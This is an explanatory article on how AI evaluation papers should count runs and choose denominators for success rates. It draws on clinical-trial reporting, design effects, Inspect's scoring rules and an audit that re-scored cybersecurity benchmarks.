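# Attempted, scored and historical runs: how AI evaluation papers should report N

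## What counts as a run, and which numbers a paper can report

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do by setting it tasks and checking the results. A task may be an exam question, a bug in a code repository or a slow program to speed up, and a fixed collection of tasks is called a benchmark. The paper usually gives a success rate, which is the number of successes divided by some number of runs or tasks, called the denominator. It also gives an N, the number of observations behind the rate. Evaluators have to choose which runs count towards the denominator and N, because they start more runs than they score and often score more than they use to support the paper's main claim.

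The gap can be wide with agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent up to eight hours per run to make a scientific program faster, and a failed connection to the model could end a run at any point.

Conventions for reporting these numbers are new. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that papers too rarely give the number of runs behind a score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of test items and the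 number of evaluation runs, but its summary checklist has no line for failed runs.

### One word, several units

Liu and colleagues use "run" for one agent's session on one task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, a run is a pass over the whole benchmark, so ten runs over 500 tasks make 5,000 single-task sessions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls a single try at a test item a "trial". It uses "testing run" for a whole set of evaluations presented to a model.

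The word "attempt" is ambiguous too. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), one run contains several attempts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 made 1,066 attempts in 134 runs on one question set. Letta, which makes software for agents, has an evaluation tool whose "total_attempted" field leaves out every sample that ended in an error.

The attempted run is the safest unit to begin with. A run counts as attempted once someone starts a model on a task, whether or not the run finishes or receives a score.

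### From launch to published score

In an invented example, a team plans to test one model on 50 tasks, with four repetitions of each. The design has 200 planned cells. A planned cell is one combination of task, model, condition and repetition, set before any run starts.

Some cells never get a usable run. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes an experiment designed with 1,440 cells, of which 1,227 have a recorded run. One of the five models accounts for 171 of the 213 missing cells.

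The invented team launches all 200 cells. Its harness (the software that sends tasks to the model, runs the model's actions and collects the results) prepares a working environment for each cell. Of these 200 first attempts, 182 finish and receive a verdict. Twelve are errored runs, which means that a fault stopped them: the model provider's API (the harness's connection to the model) failed, or a container or the scorer crashed. The other six are unscored runs, which finished but received no usable verdict from the grader model.

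An infrastructure failure is one that evaluators attribute to the testing machinery rather than to the model. One way to judge the cause is by when the failure happened. *InfraBench* (2026) retries an attempt that fails during setup and does not score the failure. Once the agent has begun work, the attempt counts, even if the agent breaks its own network.

The number of trials lost to infrastructure failures varies widely. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, leaves roughly 27% of trials out of its breakdown of agent failures for reasons such as runner failures, provider interruptions, authentication errors, sandbox crashes and setup timeouts. It keeps trials in which the agent ran out of working time. The grader checks whatever state the agent left, and 11.8% of these graded timeouts passed. *AOS-Bench* (2026) lost far fewer trials, with 36 that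 stopped before grading and 1,309 healthy ones. Harness faults stopped 34 of the 36, and the other two stopped because the model refused to continue. None of the 36 received a score, although the two refusals are hard to call infrastructure failures.

The invented team now reruns its twelve errored cells once each, which brings the total to 212 attempts. Eight reruns receive a verdict and four error again. *Async-RBench* (2026) requires a rerun to keep the same task, model, mode, repetition index and configuration, and to replace the attempt it repeats. It does not accept a low score as a reason to rerun, since that would give the model a second chance after a valid failure instead of filling a cell left empty by a fault.

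Reruns can bias a result even under that rule. *Handling Errors*, the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software Inspect, gives the example of a bug in an agent that only certain inputs trigger. Those inputs get more tries and so a better chance of success. The institute advises evaluators to compare retried samples with the others afterwards. A rerun can also change the task. Liu and colleagues let some interrupted sessions continue with their history intact and a new eight-hour limit. In an early snapshot of their data, 10 of 91 such sessions took more than eight hours in total.

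A scored run is an attempted run that received a verdict and counts toward the reported metric. The invented team has 190 scored runs, one in each of 190 cells, and 95 are successes. Another ten cells have no scored run because four errored twice and six had no usable verdict.

A run can be judged and still be left out of the metric. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, planned 16,000 requests to 16 models on 100 programming problems and got 15,995 judged responses. The five missing responses were all for the same problem, so the team dropped that problem for every model to keep the comparison even, and analysed the remaining 15,840 runs. This discarded 155 valid verdicts and changed no model's pass rate by more than 0.72 percentage points.

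The last step is to aggregate the scores. *SpatialBench* (2025), a benchmark of biological data analysis, averages the runs within each task and then averages the tasks, so a task with two passes in three runs contributes 2/3. If some tasks have fewer scored runs than others, this mean can differ from the pass rate over all scored runs pooled together, because a task with one scored run counts as much as a task with four. For the invented team, suppose that the two figures agree.

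| Count in the invented example | Number | Success rate with this denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs | 190 | 50.0% |
| Planned cells | 200 | 47.5% |
| Attempted runs | 212 | 44.8% |
| Errored runs | 16 | – |
| Unscored runs | 6 | – |

All three rates have the same numerator, 95 successes. The 50% figure is the success rate among runs that finished and were graded. The 47.5% figure is the success rate if empty cells are counted as failures. The 44.8% figure is successes per launch, so every crash lowers it, even if a rerun later produced a score.

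If a paper also reports its coverage, readers can convert between the figures. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) defines coverage as scored runs divided by planned runs and reports 2,062 of 2,073, or 99.47%, for one suite of experiments. The invented team has 95% coverage, so a reader can multiply its 50% by 0.95 to get 47.5%, and can also work out bounds on the rate that all 200 cells would have given.

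Liu and colleagues give a fuller account than most, and it shows that one experiment can yield several values of N. They scored 768 runs, three for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks. They chose which three to score by completion time and status, because choosing the highest-scoring runs would have risked the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of several noisy results to overstate true performance. They also list 215 API failures, 108 cancellations, 18 runtime errors, 4 runs with an indeterminate error, 4 with a missing or faulty verifier result, 13 that a continuation replaced and 65 valid but surplus runs, which brings the total to 1,195. Their results table for these agents uses only each agent's median-reward run on each task, or 256 runs.

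### Why 422 runs are not a sample of 422

Before the main evaluation, the invented team made 60 development runs, which are runs for writing or adjusting the prompt, harness, scorer or tasks. It also kept 150 historical runs from an older harness. A historical run uses an earlier version of the prompt, harness, scorer or benchmark than the final protocol does. Adding the development and historical runs to the 212 attempts gives 422.

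That total measures the work done, which is relevant to how much money and computing time the project used and how often the team had a chance to look at results and change something. A sample size, by contrast, is the number of observations of one quantity under one set of conditions. The prompt changed between development runs, often because of what earlier runs had shown, so the development runs do not measure the system that the paper describes. The historical runs measure the model inside a different harness. Suppose that all 150 received a score and 45 succeeded, a rate of 30%. Pooling them with the 190 scored runs gives 140 out of 340, or 41.2%, which is not the success rate of either harness.

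A paper's primary evidence is the runs that support its main claim and were made under the final, fixed protocol. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* counts 3,997 of its 4,396 attempts toward its reported results, excluding 34 from pilot cells and 365 from runs with other prompts. *VeriEvolve* (2026) uses development and diagnostic runs to study how its method works but does not pool them with primary outcomes. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) lists four earlier mean scores for one system, between 40.14 and 43.52, but reports only the final snapshot as its result. Runs are far easier to sort if they are labeled from the start, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to tag each log as a debugging, development or final test run.

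### Why 200 runs on 50 tasks are not 200 observations

Even the primary runs contain less information than their number suggests. A success rate from 50 tasks is an estimate, and another 50 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different one. The standard error measures how widely such estimates typically scatter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for pass-or-fail scores, where p is the observed rate and n the number of independent observations:

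SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. If the team repeated the whole evaluation many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true rate. With p = 0.5 and n = 190, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points and the interval runs from 42.9% to 57.1%.

The formula requires independent observations, but four runs of one task are not independent because they share its difficulty. If the task is far beyond the model, all four fail, and the last three add almost no information to the first. Zhou and colleagues found that all five runs passed or all five failed on 79.7% of problems, averaged over the 16 models.

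Survey statisticians handle the problem with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) takes over from Kish's work on sampling:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of runs per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. The runs can be treated as independent if ρ = 0, but if ρ = 1, runs of the same task always agree and the team effectively has 50 observations, however often it repeats the tasks. Zhou and colleagues measured a median ρ of 0.744. With that value and the invented team's 3.8 scored runs per task, the design effect is about 3.1. The 190 runs then give as much information as roughly 62 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 37.5% and 62.5%.

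The mistake is easy to miss because the rate itself stays at 50%. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains, counting repeated generations separately doesn't change the estimate, only shrinks the error around it. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), with fifteen tasks and five repetitions, puts the shrinkage at a factor of about 1.5. Someone who entered 422 in the formula would get a margin of 4.8 points, well under half the 12.5 that the tasks support. Miller recommends averaging the repetitions within each task and computing the standard error across the task averages.

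The right width for the interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of its statistical guidance, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). If the invented team wants to speak only about its 50 tasks, their difficulty no longer counts as random. Only the variation between runs remains, and with the same borrowed ρ the interval narrows to between 46.4% and 53.6%. The pooled interval is wrong for both purposes. Zhou and colleagues found it about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set.

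Repeating runs on the same tasks adds little precision to a claim about new tasks. On the benchmark that Zhou and colleagues used, unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by at most 14%. Adding tasks helps more, so a paper that reports only its number of runs leaves out the number of tasks, which matters most for a general claim.

### Where evaluators disagree

Choosing which of these counts to use as the denominator of a success rate takes judgment, and evaluators disagree about which failures to include. *InfraBench* scores an attempt as zero when the agent damages its environment so badly that the verifier cannot run. *Async-RBench* never records a missing score as zero. *From Evidence to Action* excludes infrastructure losses from its scored-only analyses but counts every unscored run as unsuccessful in its paired comparison of harnesses.

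Papers also differ on which earlier runs count. The cautious rule is to exclude all development and historical runs, but that can mean repeating an eight-hour run after a small change.

Researchers also disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Liu and colleagues published a table of every run they set aside, so readers can check the sums. *When the harness decides success* (2026) relies on preregistration, a dated public commitment to hypotheses, methods and exclusion rules made before the data exist. One of its 9,680 episodes failed because the provider's service was unavailable, and the plan already required a single rerun in that case.

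## The case for counting every attempted run

Readers usually take a success rate as a forecast of how often a model will succeed on similar tasks. The user gets nothing useful if the software crashes, the model refuses, or its output is unusable. A rate calculated only from scored runs leaves out many of these cases, so it can overstate how often the model succeeds.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, apply this reasoning in a planned experiment. They will tell models to write out their reasoning in English or one of seven other languages, and measure how the instruction affects accuracy and cost. A model may ignore the instruction, run out of space or return nothing valid. Zhu and Wang count these failures as effects of the instruction because they want to know what it would do in deployment.

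Dividing by the number of valid answers also favours a model that rarely gives one. If a model answers only the 20 easiest of 1,000 questions and gets them all right, it scores 100%, while a model that answers all 1,000 and gets 900 right scores 90%.

Exclusion rules give the evaluator discretion too. Someone must decide whether a container died by itself or because of a command the model ran, and that person often knows how each decision would change the score. Suppose the invented team with 200 planned cells relabels ten of its 95 failed runs as infrastructure failures. Its rate over scored runs rises from 50.0% (95 of 190) to 52.8% (95 of 180), although the model did nothing differently. Its rate over planned cells stays at 47.5%, because a failed run and an excluded run both leave a cell without a success. The team could still raise that rate by rerunning the ten cells, so evaluators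 who count every cell also need a strict rule about reruns.

Counting every attempt lowers the invented team's rate from 47.5% to 44.8% and makes the rate depend on how often the evaluator retries failed runs. A team that restarts a dead container five times before giving up reports a lower rate than a team that restarts it once. The number of planned cells is a steadier denominator because reruns don't change it. The number of attempts still belongs in the paper, since it shows how many launches the team needed to fill those cells.

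### The precedent from clinical trials

Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem. In a randomised trial, they assign patients by chance to a new treatment or a comparison treatment, so the two groups start out alike on average. Some patients then stop or switch treatment, or lose contact with the researchers. Intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group, whatever treatment they went on to take.

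Suppose a trial gives a useless drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 60 recover in each group. Of the 40 who do not recover on the drug, 20 stop taking it because of side effects. If the researchers drop those 20, the drug's recovery rate becomes 60 out of 80, or 75%, and the drug seems to beat the placebo by 15 points. Intention-to-treat analysis counts all 100 patients in each group, so it compares 60% with 60%. *Reporting of participant flow diagrams in published reports of randomized trials* (2011) explains that participants whom researchers exclude after allocation are unlikely to be representative of everyone in the study.

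Trial reports also have a standard way to account for such losses, a guideline called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) that first appeared in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current version, which has a 30-item checklist and a diagram that follows participants through each stage of the trial. New checklist items include who is in each analysis, with "all randomised participants" as the example, and how the researchers handled missing data.

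The parts of the checklist about numbers apply to an AI evaluation with little change. The invented team could fill them in as follows.

| What CONSORT 2025 asks for | The invented AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Participants randomly assigned | 200 planned cells |
| Participants who received the intended treatment | 196 cells with a run that finished |
| Participants in the primary analysis | 190 cells with a scored run, or all 200 |
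| Losses and exclusions, with reasons | 4 cells errored twice, 6 had no usable verdict |
| Handling of missing data | Left out (50.0%) or counted as failures (47.5%) |

CONSORT recommends reporting most of these numbers separately for each group. The equivalent in AI evaluation is to report separate counts for each model, prompt or harness being compared, because a total can hide that most of the lost runs came from one of them.

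CONSORT does not require intention-to-treat analysis. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that the guideline does not prescribe correct methods for every trial. Researchers who follow it account for every participant, whereas intention-to-treat is a choice about whom to analyse. An evaluator could follow CONSORT's example in full and still put only the 190 scored runs in the denominator.

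There is some evidence that the checklist helps. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 checklist items more completely. They add that this cannot prove a causal effect, and journals that endorse a guideline may well have already been more careful.

### How far the analogy goes

The analogy works best when an evaluation compares two things. Suppose one harness crashes on large code repositories and another does not. If the evaluator drops the crashed runs, the first harness is scored only on the smaller and perhaps easier tasks, much as the useless drug was judged only on the patients who tolerated it. The same can happen with two models or two prompts whenever one makes a fault more likely.

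The analogy with clinical trials is weaker in other respects. A trial gives different treatments to different people and relies on chance to make the groups similar, but a benchmark usually gives the same tasks to every model. Evaluators can therefore restore a fair comparison by dropping a troublesome task for every model, as Zhou, Wen and colleagues did with one programming problem. Medical researchers cannot do this, because no patient is in both groups. However, dropping a task changes the set of tasks that the score describes.

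Unlike patients, runs can also be repeated from the same starting point. An evaluator can restore a clean container and start the task again, so a crash need not leave a permanent gap in the data. This weakens the case for treating every crash as a final outcome, but it also makes selective reruns possible.

Lost runs also differ from patient dropouts in their causes. If patients stop taking a drug because of side effects, that is evidence about the drug, and future patients will have the same side effects. But a container that runs out of disk space on the evaluator's server may be no evidence about the model, and the model's users may never meet that fault. The argument from users' experience is therefore a better reason to count refusals and useless output than to count faults in the evaluator's own systems.

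Intention-to-treat analysis determines which group a patient is counted in, but researchers must still find out whether a patient who left the trial recovered, or make an assumption about it. Similarly, the outcome of a planned cell that never produced a score is unknown. Counting it as a failure is an extra assumption, and it gives the lowest success rate that the missing cells allow.

### What re-scoring shows

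The choice of denominator can decide almost the whole score when a model's output is hard to read. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions in 23 tasks, and ran ten models on them. Because they stored the raw outputs, they could apply a different scoring rule to the same text. They call this re-scoring, and any difference in the score comes from the rule. They use the term re-generation for producing new outputs after a change to the prompt or the generation settings, and the new text may differ for several reasons at once.

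They compared dividing the correct answers by all questions with dividing them by only the valid answers, which are those the scoring program can read. The first rate equals the second multiplied by the share of valid answers, just as coverage relates the rates for planned and scored runs, so the two rates differ more as that share falls.

The largest gap came from a task in CTI-Bench, a cyber threat intelligence benchmark. Given a description of a known software vulnerability, the model must end its response with a line containing only the public catalogue code for the underlying weakness. Gemma-4, an open-weight model from Google, gave 2 readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. Another 945 outputs contained text but no code from the catalogue, and some of them repeated one number many times. Because the benchmark's own rule excludes unreadable answers, Gemma-4 scored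 100% and ranked first among the ten models, though it scored 0.2% and ranked last when all 1,000 questions were counted.

Berriche and colleagues list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two rates differ by more than five points. This table shows five of them.

| Model | Task | Over valid answers | Over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | CTI-Bench, root causes | 100.0% | 0.2% |
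| Primus-Nemotron | SECURE, software weaknesses | 100.0% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.3 | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 66.1% | 24.7% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | CTI-Bench, multiple choice | 67.6% | 49.8% |
| Foundation-Sec | CTI-Bench, root causes | 69.1% | 63.6% |

Llama-3.3 and RedSage-Qwen3 score almost the same on the multiple-choice task when only valid answers count, but RedSage-Qwen3 leads by 25 points when all questions count. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two proprietary models in the audit, appear in none of the 19 combinations. Counting only valid answers therefore helped the models whose output the program often could not read, and did little for the two that followed the format.

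AthenaBench, another benchmark in the audit, has a task in which the model rates how severe a vulnerability is. The benchmark takes the mean absolute deviation (MAD) between the model's ratings and the official ones on a ten-point scale, and converts it into a percentage:

score = max(0, 1 − MAD/7.7) × 100

The released code leaves out answers it cannot parse. When Berriche and colleagues restored these answers and gave each the maximum deviation of 10, the scores of nine models changed. Gemma-4 had the largest drop, from 85.4% to zero, and the median drop across the affected models was 55.9 points.

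The 55.9-point drop comes from both a larger denominator and a harsh penalty. The score reaches zero at a mean deviation of 7.7, so an unreadable answer, which counts as a deviation of 10, lowers the average more than an answer worth zero would. By this formula, a model whose readable answers earn 85.4% falls to zero once about 74% of its answers are unreadable. This complication doesn't arise in the table's accuracy tasks, where an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

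The audit also found that the documentation of seven of the eight benchmarks does not specify a denominator, which leaves the choice to each team's discretion. Two teams can run the same benchmark, choose different denominators and both claim to have followed the documentation.

### A narrow rule for exclusions

Few evaluators would count a run as the model's failure if the request never reached the model, so the rule needs a boundary. Zhu and Wang count whatever happens as an outcome once the software that runs the model begins to examine the content of the request.

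Every request that crosses the boundary falls into exactly one of twelve outcome classes, and only a correct answer counts as a success. Timeouts, malformed output, exhausted memory, content-policy refusals and prompts that exceed the model's input limit count as failures. Runtime errors, crashes and runs that the operator cancels also count as failures, and they trigger a review that may stop the experiment. The team may not rerun them in the hope of a better result.

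Apart from duplicate records, Zhu and Wang exclude a run only if it failed before the agent started work, because of a fault in the connection, the host machine or the start-up process. The evaluator must also show that the fault was independent of the experimental condition. The evaluator may then replace the run once, under a new identity, and must keep both records. *InfraBench* also draws its line at the start of the agent's work, but Zhu and Wang add the limit on replacements and put the burden of proof on the evaluator.

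The boundary is this strict because the experiment compares languages, and the same question takes more tokens (the units of text a model processes) in some languages than in others. A run with a longer prompt is more likely to exceed the input limit, run out of memory or time out. If the team excluded these failures as technical faults, it would remove part of the disadvantage it set out to measure, and the results would improve most for the languages that need the most tokens.

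Zhu and Wang apply the same logic to accuracy and cost. They plan to report the probability that a run is both correct and below a given cost, rather than the accuracy of only the runs below that cost. If 20 of 100 runs finish within a minute and 18 of those are correct, the fast runs are 90% accurate, but a user who can wait only a minute has an 18% chance of getting a correct answer.

They do not treat every gap in the data as a model failure. If the power meter fails during a run, they keep the answer and mark only the energy reading as missing. They then calculate how much the result could change if the missing reading were as low or as high as possible. This is more cautious than filling in a single number. Evaluators could treat missing verdicts the same way.

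Zhu and Wang's plan is still untested on the cases they wrote it for. They have reported no results from models, and none of the 40 scheduled records in their trial of the software ended in an infrastructure error. The word "demonstrably" may also be hard to apply, because a long prompt can create a load that makes the host machine fail, and the logs may not show whether the load or the failure came first.

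### Broken equipment

The main objection is that evaluators who count every attempt blame models for faults in the test set-up. The audit itself contains good examples. When Berriche and colleagues later ran Gemma-4 on the root-cause task with a standardized set-up that changed the prompt formatting, generation settings and answer extraction, the model scored 70.9%. They did not test which change made the difference, but the earlier score of 0.2% understated the model's ability.

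On another benchmark, CyberMetric, the prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X is a letter. Foundation-Sec returned nothing on 490 of 500 questions. The scorer counted these as wrong, as the strict rule requires, and the model scored 1.0%. It scored 85.2% with a repaired prompt and the rest of the standardized set-up. On a third benchmark, an output limit made every request to GPT-5.4 fail, but the scorer still gave the model 0.3%.

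The argument from users' experience is also weaker when a program can't parse the output but a person could read it. On RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged often gave the correct letter and then continued in prose. It scored 0.3% under an exact-match rule and 80.0% under a rule based on the start of the response. A person reading those responses would have had the answer. None of the eight benchmarks was designed to test whether a model follows a format, so a score that is low only because of format measures something unintended.

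Defenders of the full denominator may reply that a paper can report both rates. Berriche and colleagues count unreadable answers as wrong but report the share of invalid responses separately, and they call their choice of denominator defensible. They would exclude a question from both the numerator and the denominator if the model that grades the answers failed, but this never happened in their evaluation. Under CONSORT 2025, clinical trial reports should likewise give both the number of participants in each analysis and the number with available data.

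Together, the scores of 100% and 0.2% show that almost none of the output was readable and that someone should look at it. Alone, the first would look like mastery and the second like incompetence. Reporting both does not settle which rate belongs in the abstract or on a leaderboard, where there is usually room for only one. If the paper is about a complete product, the rate over planned cells is the better choice, because relabelling failures cannot raise it. For a claim about what the model itself can do, even both rates may not be enough. Neither was close to the 70.9% that Gemma-4 reached later, and no choice of denominator could have produced that figure from the stored outputs. Berriche and colleagues had to change the set-up and run the model again to get it.

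## The case for scoring only valid runs

A run measures a model only if the model had a chance to do the task. If the request never reaches the model, the result depends on the equipment, and a paper that counts it as the model's failure reports a false number. Evaluators who hold this view exclude or repeat such runs.

The audit of cybersecurity benchmarks contains an extreme example. SecEval, a set of 2,189 multiple-choice questions, limits each reply to five tokens. The service Berriche and colleagues used to access GPT-5.4 requires a limit of at least 16, so it rejected every request and returned an error message. The evaluation program stored these messages as GPT-5.4's replies and searched them for the letters A to D. Chance matches produced a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

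The denominator already included all 2,189 requests, so counting every request could not have prevented this error. An evaluator who excluded failed requests would have had no runs to score and would have correctly reported no score. However, exclusion works only if the harness can tell an error message from an answer. Repeating the requests would not have helped until someone repaired the set-up, because they would have hit the same limit.

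The argument also applies when a fault stops only some of the runs. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts and a network fault stops one run in ten at random. Out of 1,000 runs, 450 succeed, 450 fail and 100 are lost. Counting the lost runs as failures gives 45%, which is too low. Leaving them out gives 450 out of 900, or 50%, and repeating them also gives about 50%. Counting them as failures also makes the score depend on the network, so two equally able models could get different scores if the network failed more often for one of them.

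Leaving out invalid runs is justified only if the faults that invalidated them had nothing to do with what the model did. Evaluators therefore need rules for deciding which failures to attribute to the model.

### How Inspect sorts outcomes

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has built-in rules for which runs count. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a scorer can give a verdict on the model, raise an error or return an unscored result, and only runs with a verdict count toward the denominator.

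A wrong answer gets the label INCORRECT and a value of zero. So does an answer in the wrong format, because Inspect's standard scorers treat a missing answer pattern as the model's mistake. This is the opposite of the CTI-Bench rule that gave Gemma-4 100% for two readable answers. If the model returns nothing, or the scorer detects a refusal, the label is NOANSWER, which also has a value of zero and stays in the denominator.

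A scoring error means that scoring itself failed, for example because the task had no usable reference answer. Inspect saves the error with the sample (its term for one item in the evaluation) and records no score. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation. Evaluators can get a success rate that leaves out errored samples only by changing this default, either to tolerate some errors or to continue regardless of errors.

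Inspect records an unscored result as "not a number" (NaN) and leaves it out of the calculation. A result usually goes unscored because Inspect cannot find a grade in the grader's reply.

| What happened | What Inspect records | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | INCORRECT, value 0 | Yes |
| Answer in the wrong format | INCORRECT, value 0 | Yes |
| Empty reply or detected refusal | NOANSWER, value 0 | Yes |
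| Scoring broke down | An error and no score | No |
| Grader gave no readable verdict | Unscored, "not a number" | No |

UK AISI illustrates the policy with four samples. The model answers the first correctly and the second incorrectly. Scoring fails on the third, and the grader's verdict on the fourth is unreadable. Only the first two count, so accuracy is 1/2.

Inspect also has an option to score partial work after an error. Suppose the third sample had failed while the model was still working, rather than during scoring. With this option on, Inspect would run the scorer on whatever the model had produced so far. If that work was incorrect, the sample would enter the denominator and the accuracy would fall to 1/3. An evaluator who counted all four samples would report 1/4.

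Readers therefore need the counts as well as the rate, and Inspect's summary does not give all of them. It reports how many samples were scored and unscored, but errors appear only in the records of individual samples. If a scorer returns nothing, the sample is missing from both counts. A paper that copies only these two counts may report a total smaller than the number of samples the evaluator ran.

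### What averaging can hide

Evaluators often run each sample several times, and Inspect calls each repetition an epoch. By default, Inspect averages a sample's epochs before it calculates the accuracy and the counts. If a sample has two epochs, one correct and one unscored, the average includes only the correct one. The sample gets 1.0, and the summary shows one scored sample and no unscored ones.

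The hypothetical team from earlier ran 50 tasks four times each, and six of the 200 runs were unscored. If those six runs belong to six different tasks, every task still has at least one verdict, so Inspect reports 50 scored samples and none unscored. The summary doesn't show that 3% of the runs have no score.

The averaging also makes refusals harder to see, because it turns NOANSWER into a zero before Inspect calculates the metrics. The individual epoch scores keep all of this information, so authors can still report it if they count outcomes before averaging.

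### Whose failure was it?

Inspect attributes an unreadable response to the model that produced it, so an unreadable answer counts as a failure by the tested model, and an unreadable verdict from the grader counts as a failure of measurement. UK AISI provides standard codes for recording why a response couldn't be scored. Some cover an invalid format, a refusal or an empty reply from the tested model, and there are separate codes for failures of the grader and of the rest of the scorer.

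This rule is easy to apply, but a model's bad response can have a cause outside the model. RedSage-Bench, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, ends each reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning contains a line break, so the benchmark cut off every reply before the answer began. Berriche and colleagues recorded a score of 0.0%, which rose to 85.9% once they removed the stop and let the reasoning finish. Inspect's rule would have counted the empty replies as Qwen3.6's failures.

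A scorer can also mark an answer as badly formatted for lacking something the prompt never requested. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested how well 42 deployments (model versions reached through a particular service or machine) write input files for particle physics software. One scorer required an output folder name that the prompt did not mention, and no deployment passed. After Singh and Vempati corrected the scorer and rescored the same responses, four passed.

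Grader models make mistakes that are harder to notice, because a wrong verdict can still be readable. Berriche and colleagues had two people check 120 deliberately difficult gradings, and the grader model was wrong on seven. Such verdicts stay in the denominator, because an unscored category catches only the failures that software can detect.

### When evaluators may run a task again

Several benchmarks from 2026 allow reruns, but they differ in how much they leave to judgement.

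*Async-RBench* measures how agents respond when helper agents return results mid-task. Its team reruns an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault made it impossible to score. An agent that uses up its budget still receives its normal score. Each planned cell contributes exactly one valid score, and the team never picks the best of several valid attempts.

Singh and Vempati rerun any call that ended in a quota error, a server error, a timeout, a missing response or an exception in their own software. They score every completed response as it stands, however malformed. They include a deployment in the results only once it has valid records for all 31 tasks, so their 1,302 records have no gaps. The drawback is that a service too unreliable to finish the set would be absent from the results instead of scoring badly.

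*OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) gives models five rounds to improve a program that plays a game, and then tests the program. If the model's program crashes or runs out of time, the failure counts. Peng and Wang replace a trial only after an infrastructure failure, and they keep the record of the original attempt.

Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan 3,168 runs to test whether written instructions for specialised work help agents, but have not yet reported results. If something outside the agent's control interrupts a run, such as a network fault or a refused software licence, they will rerun it or flag it, and will never count the interruption as a model failure. If such interruptions recur in one cell of the design, they will report that cell as "not comparable". This is more cautious than repeating a run until it produces a score, because a recurring fault may be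 related to the agent.

In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 systems on Iraqi Arabic and knowledge of Iraqi civic life. Their software retries an empty reply or a temporary error up to twice and logs every recovery. If a model consistently refuses the same question, they score the refusal as a failure.

| Benchmark | What permits a rerun | Can a low score lead to one? | What the evaluators record |
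|---|---|---|---|
| *Async-RBench* | A documented fault that prevents scoring | No | Number of tasks and runs behind any incomplete average |
| HEPToolBench, by Singh and Vempati | Quota or server error, timeout, missing response, software exception | No | Invalid and repeated calls |
| OptiArena, by Peng and Wang | Infrastructure failure | No | The original attempt |
| SkillBuffBench, by Dong and colleagues | Interruption outside the agent's control | No | Flagged runs and cells that are not comparable |
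| Mizan, by Alseelawi and Aljumaily | Empty reply or passing error | Yes, by prompting a check | Every recovery, and public retractions |

After publishing Mizan, Alseelawi and Aljumaily noticed that two runs had scored near zero on one part of the benchmark. One of the models had done worse than random guessing on that part but performed normally on the other. They concluded that the infrastructure had failed, publicly withdrew both runs and re-evaluated the models.

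That was a reasonable conclusion, because a model that knew nothing should have done about as well as guessing. But investigating only low scores reveals only the faults that lower scores. If a fault had raised a model's result by ten points, nobody would have had a reason to look for it. Alseelawi and Aljumaily later reran every model with improved software, which removes most of this imbalance.

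*Async-RBench* instead began with a random sample of 405 run records, in which auditors compared automated decisions with human judgement. The two agreed on 96.6% of the scored items, and the auditors traced every disagreement to an infrastructure failure. The team then searched all its records for the same kinds of anomaly, repaired the environment and reran the affected runs, but kept the failures it attributed to the models. This kind of search can find a faulty run whether its score is high or low. The audit also shows that a run can have a score and still be invalid, so a rule that repeats only unscored runs would miss some invalid ones.

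### Hard cases

"Timeout" can mean two different things. In *Async-RBench*, an agent has 2,400 seconds to finish, and running out of time is an ordinary failure. Peng and Wang likewise give a program one second per move in most of their games. These limits are part of the task and apply to every contestant. By contrast, Dong and colleagues discuss a provider's API that does not respond in time, which the agent cannot control.

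Model failures and infrastructure failures can overlap. A model that writes very long answers is more likely to hit a connection's time limit, so repeating its timeouts may give it extra tries that a concise model doesn't need. This matters for Singh and Vempati, who repeat timeouts and ran 30 of their 42 deployments on one workstation with a small graphics card. Conversely, an agent may be penalized for delays it didn't cause if a slow provider uses up its 2,400 seconds. Evaluators could separate the two causes by logging time spent waiting for the provider separately from time spent on the agent's own actions.

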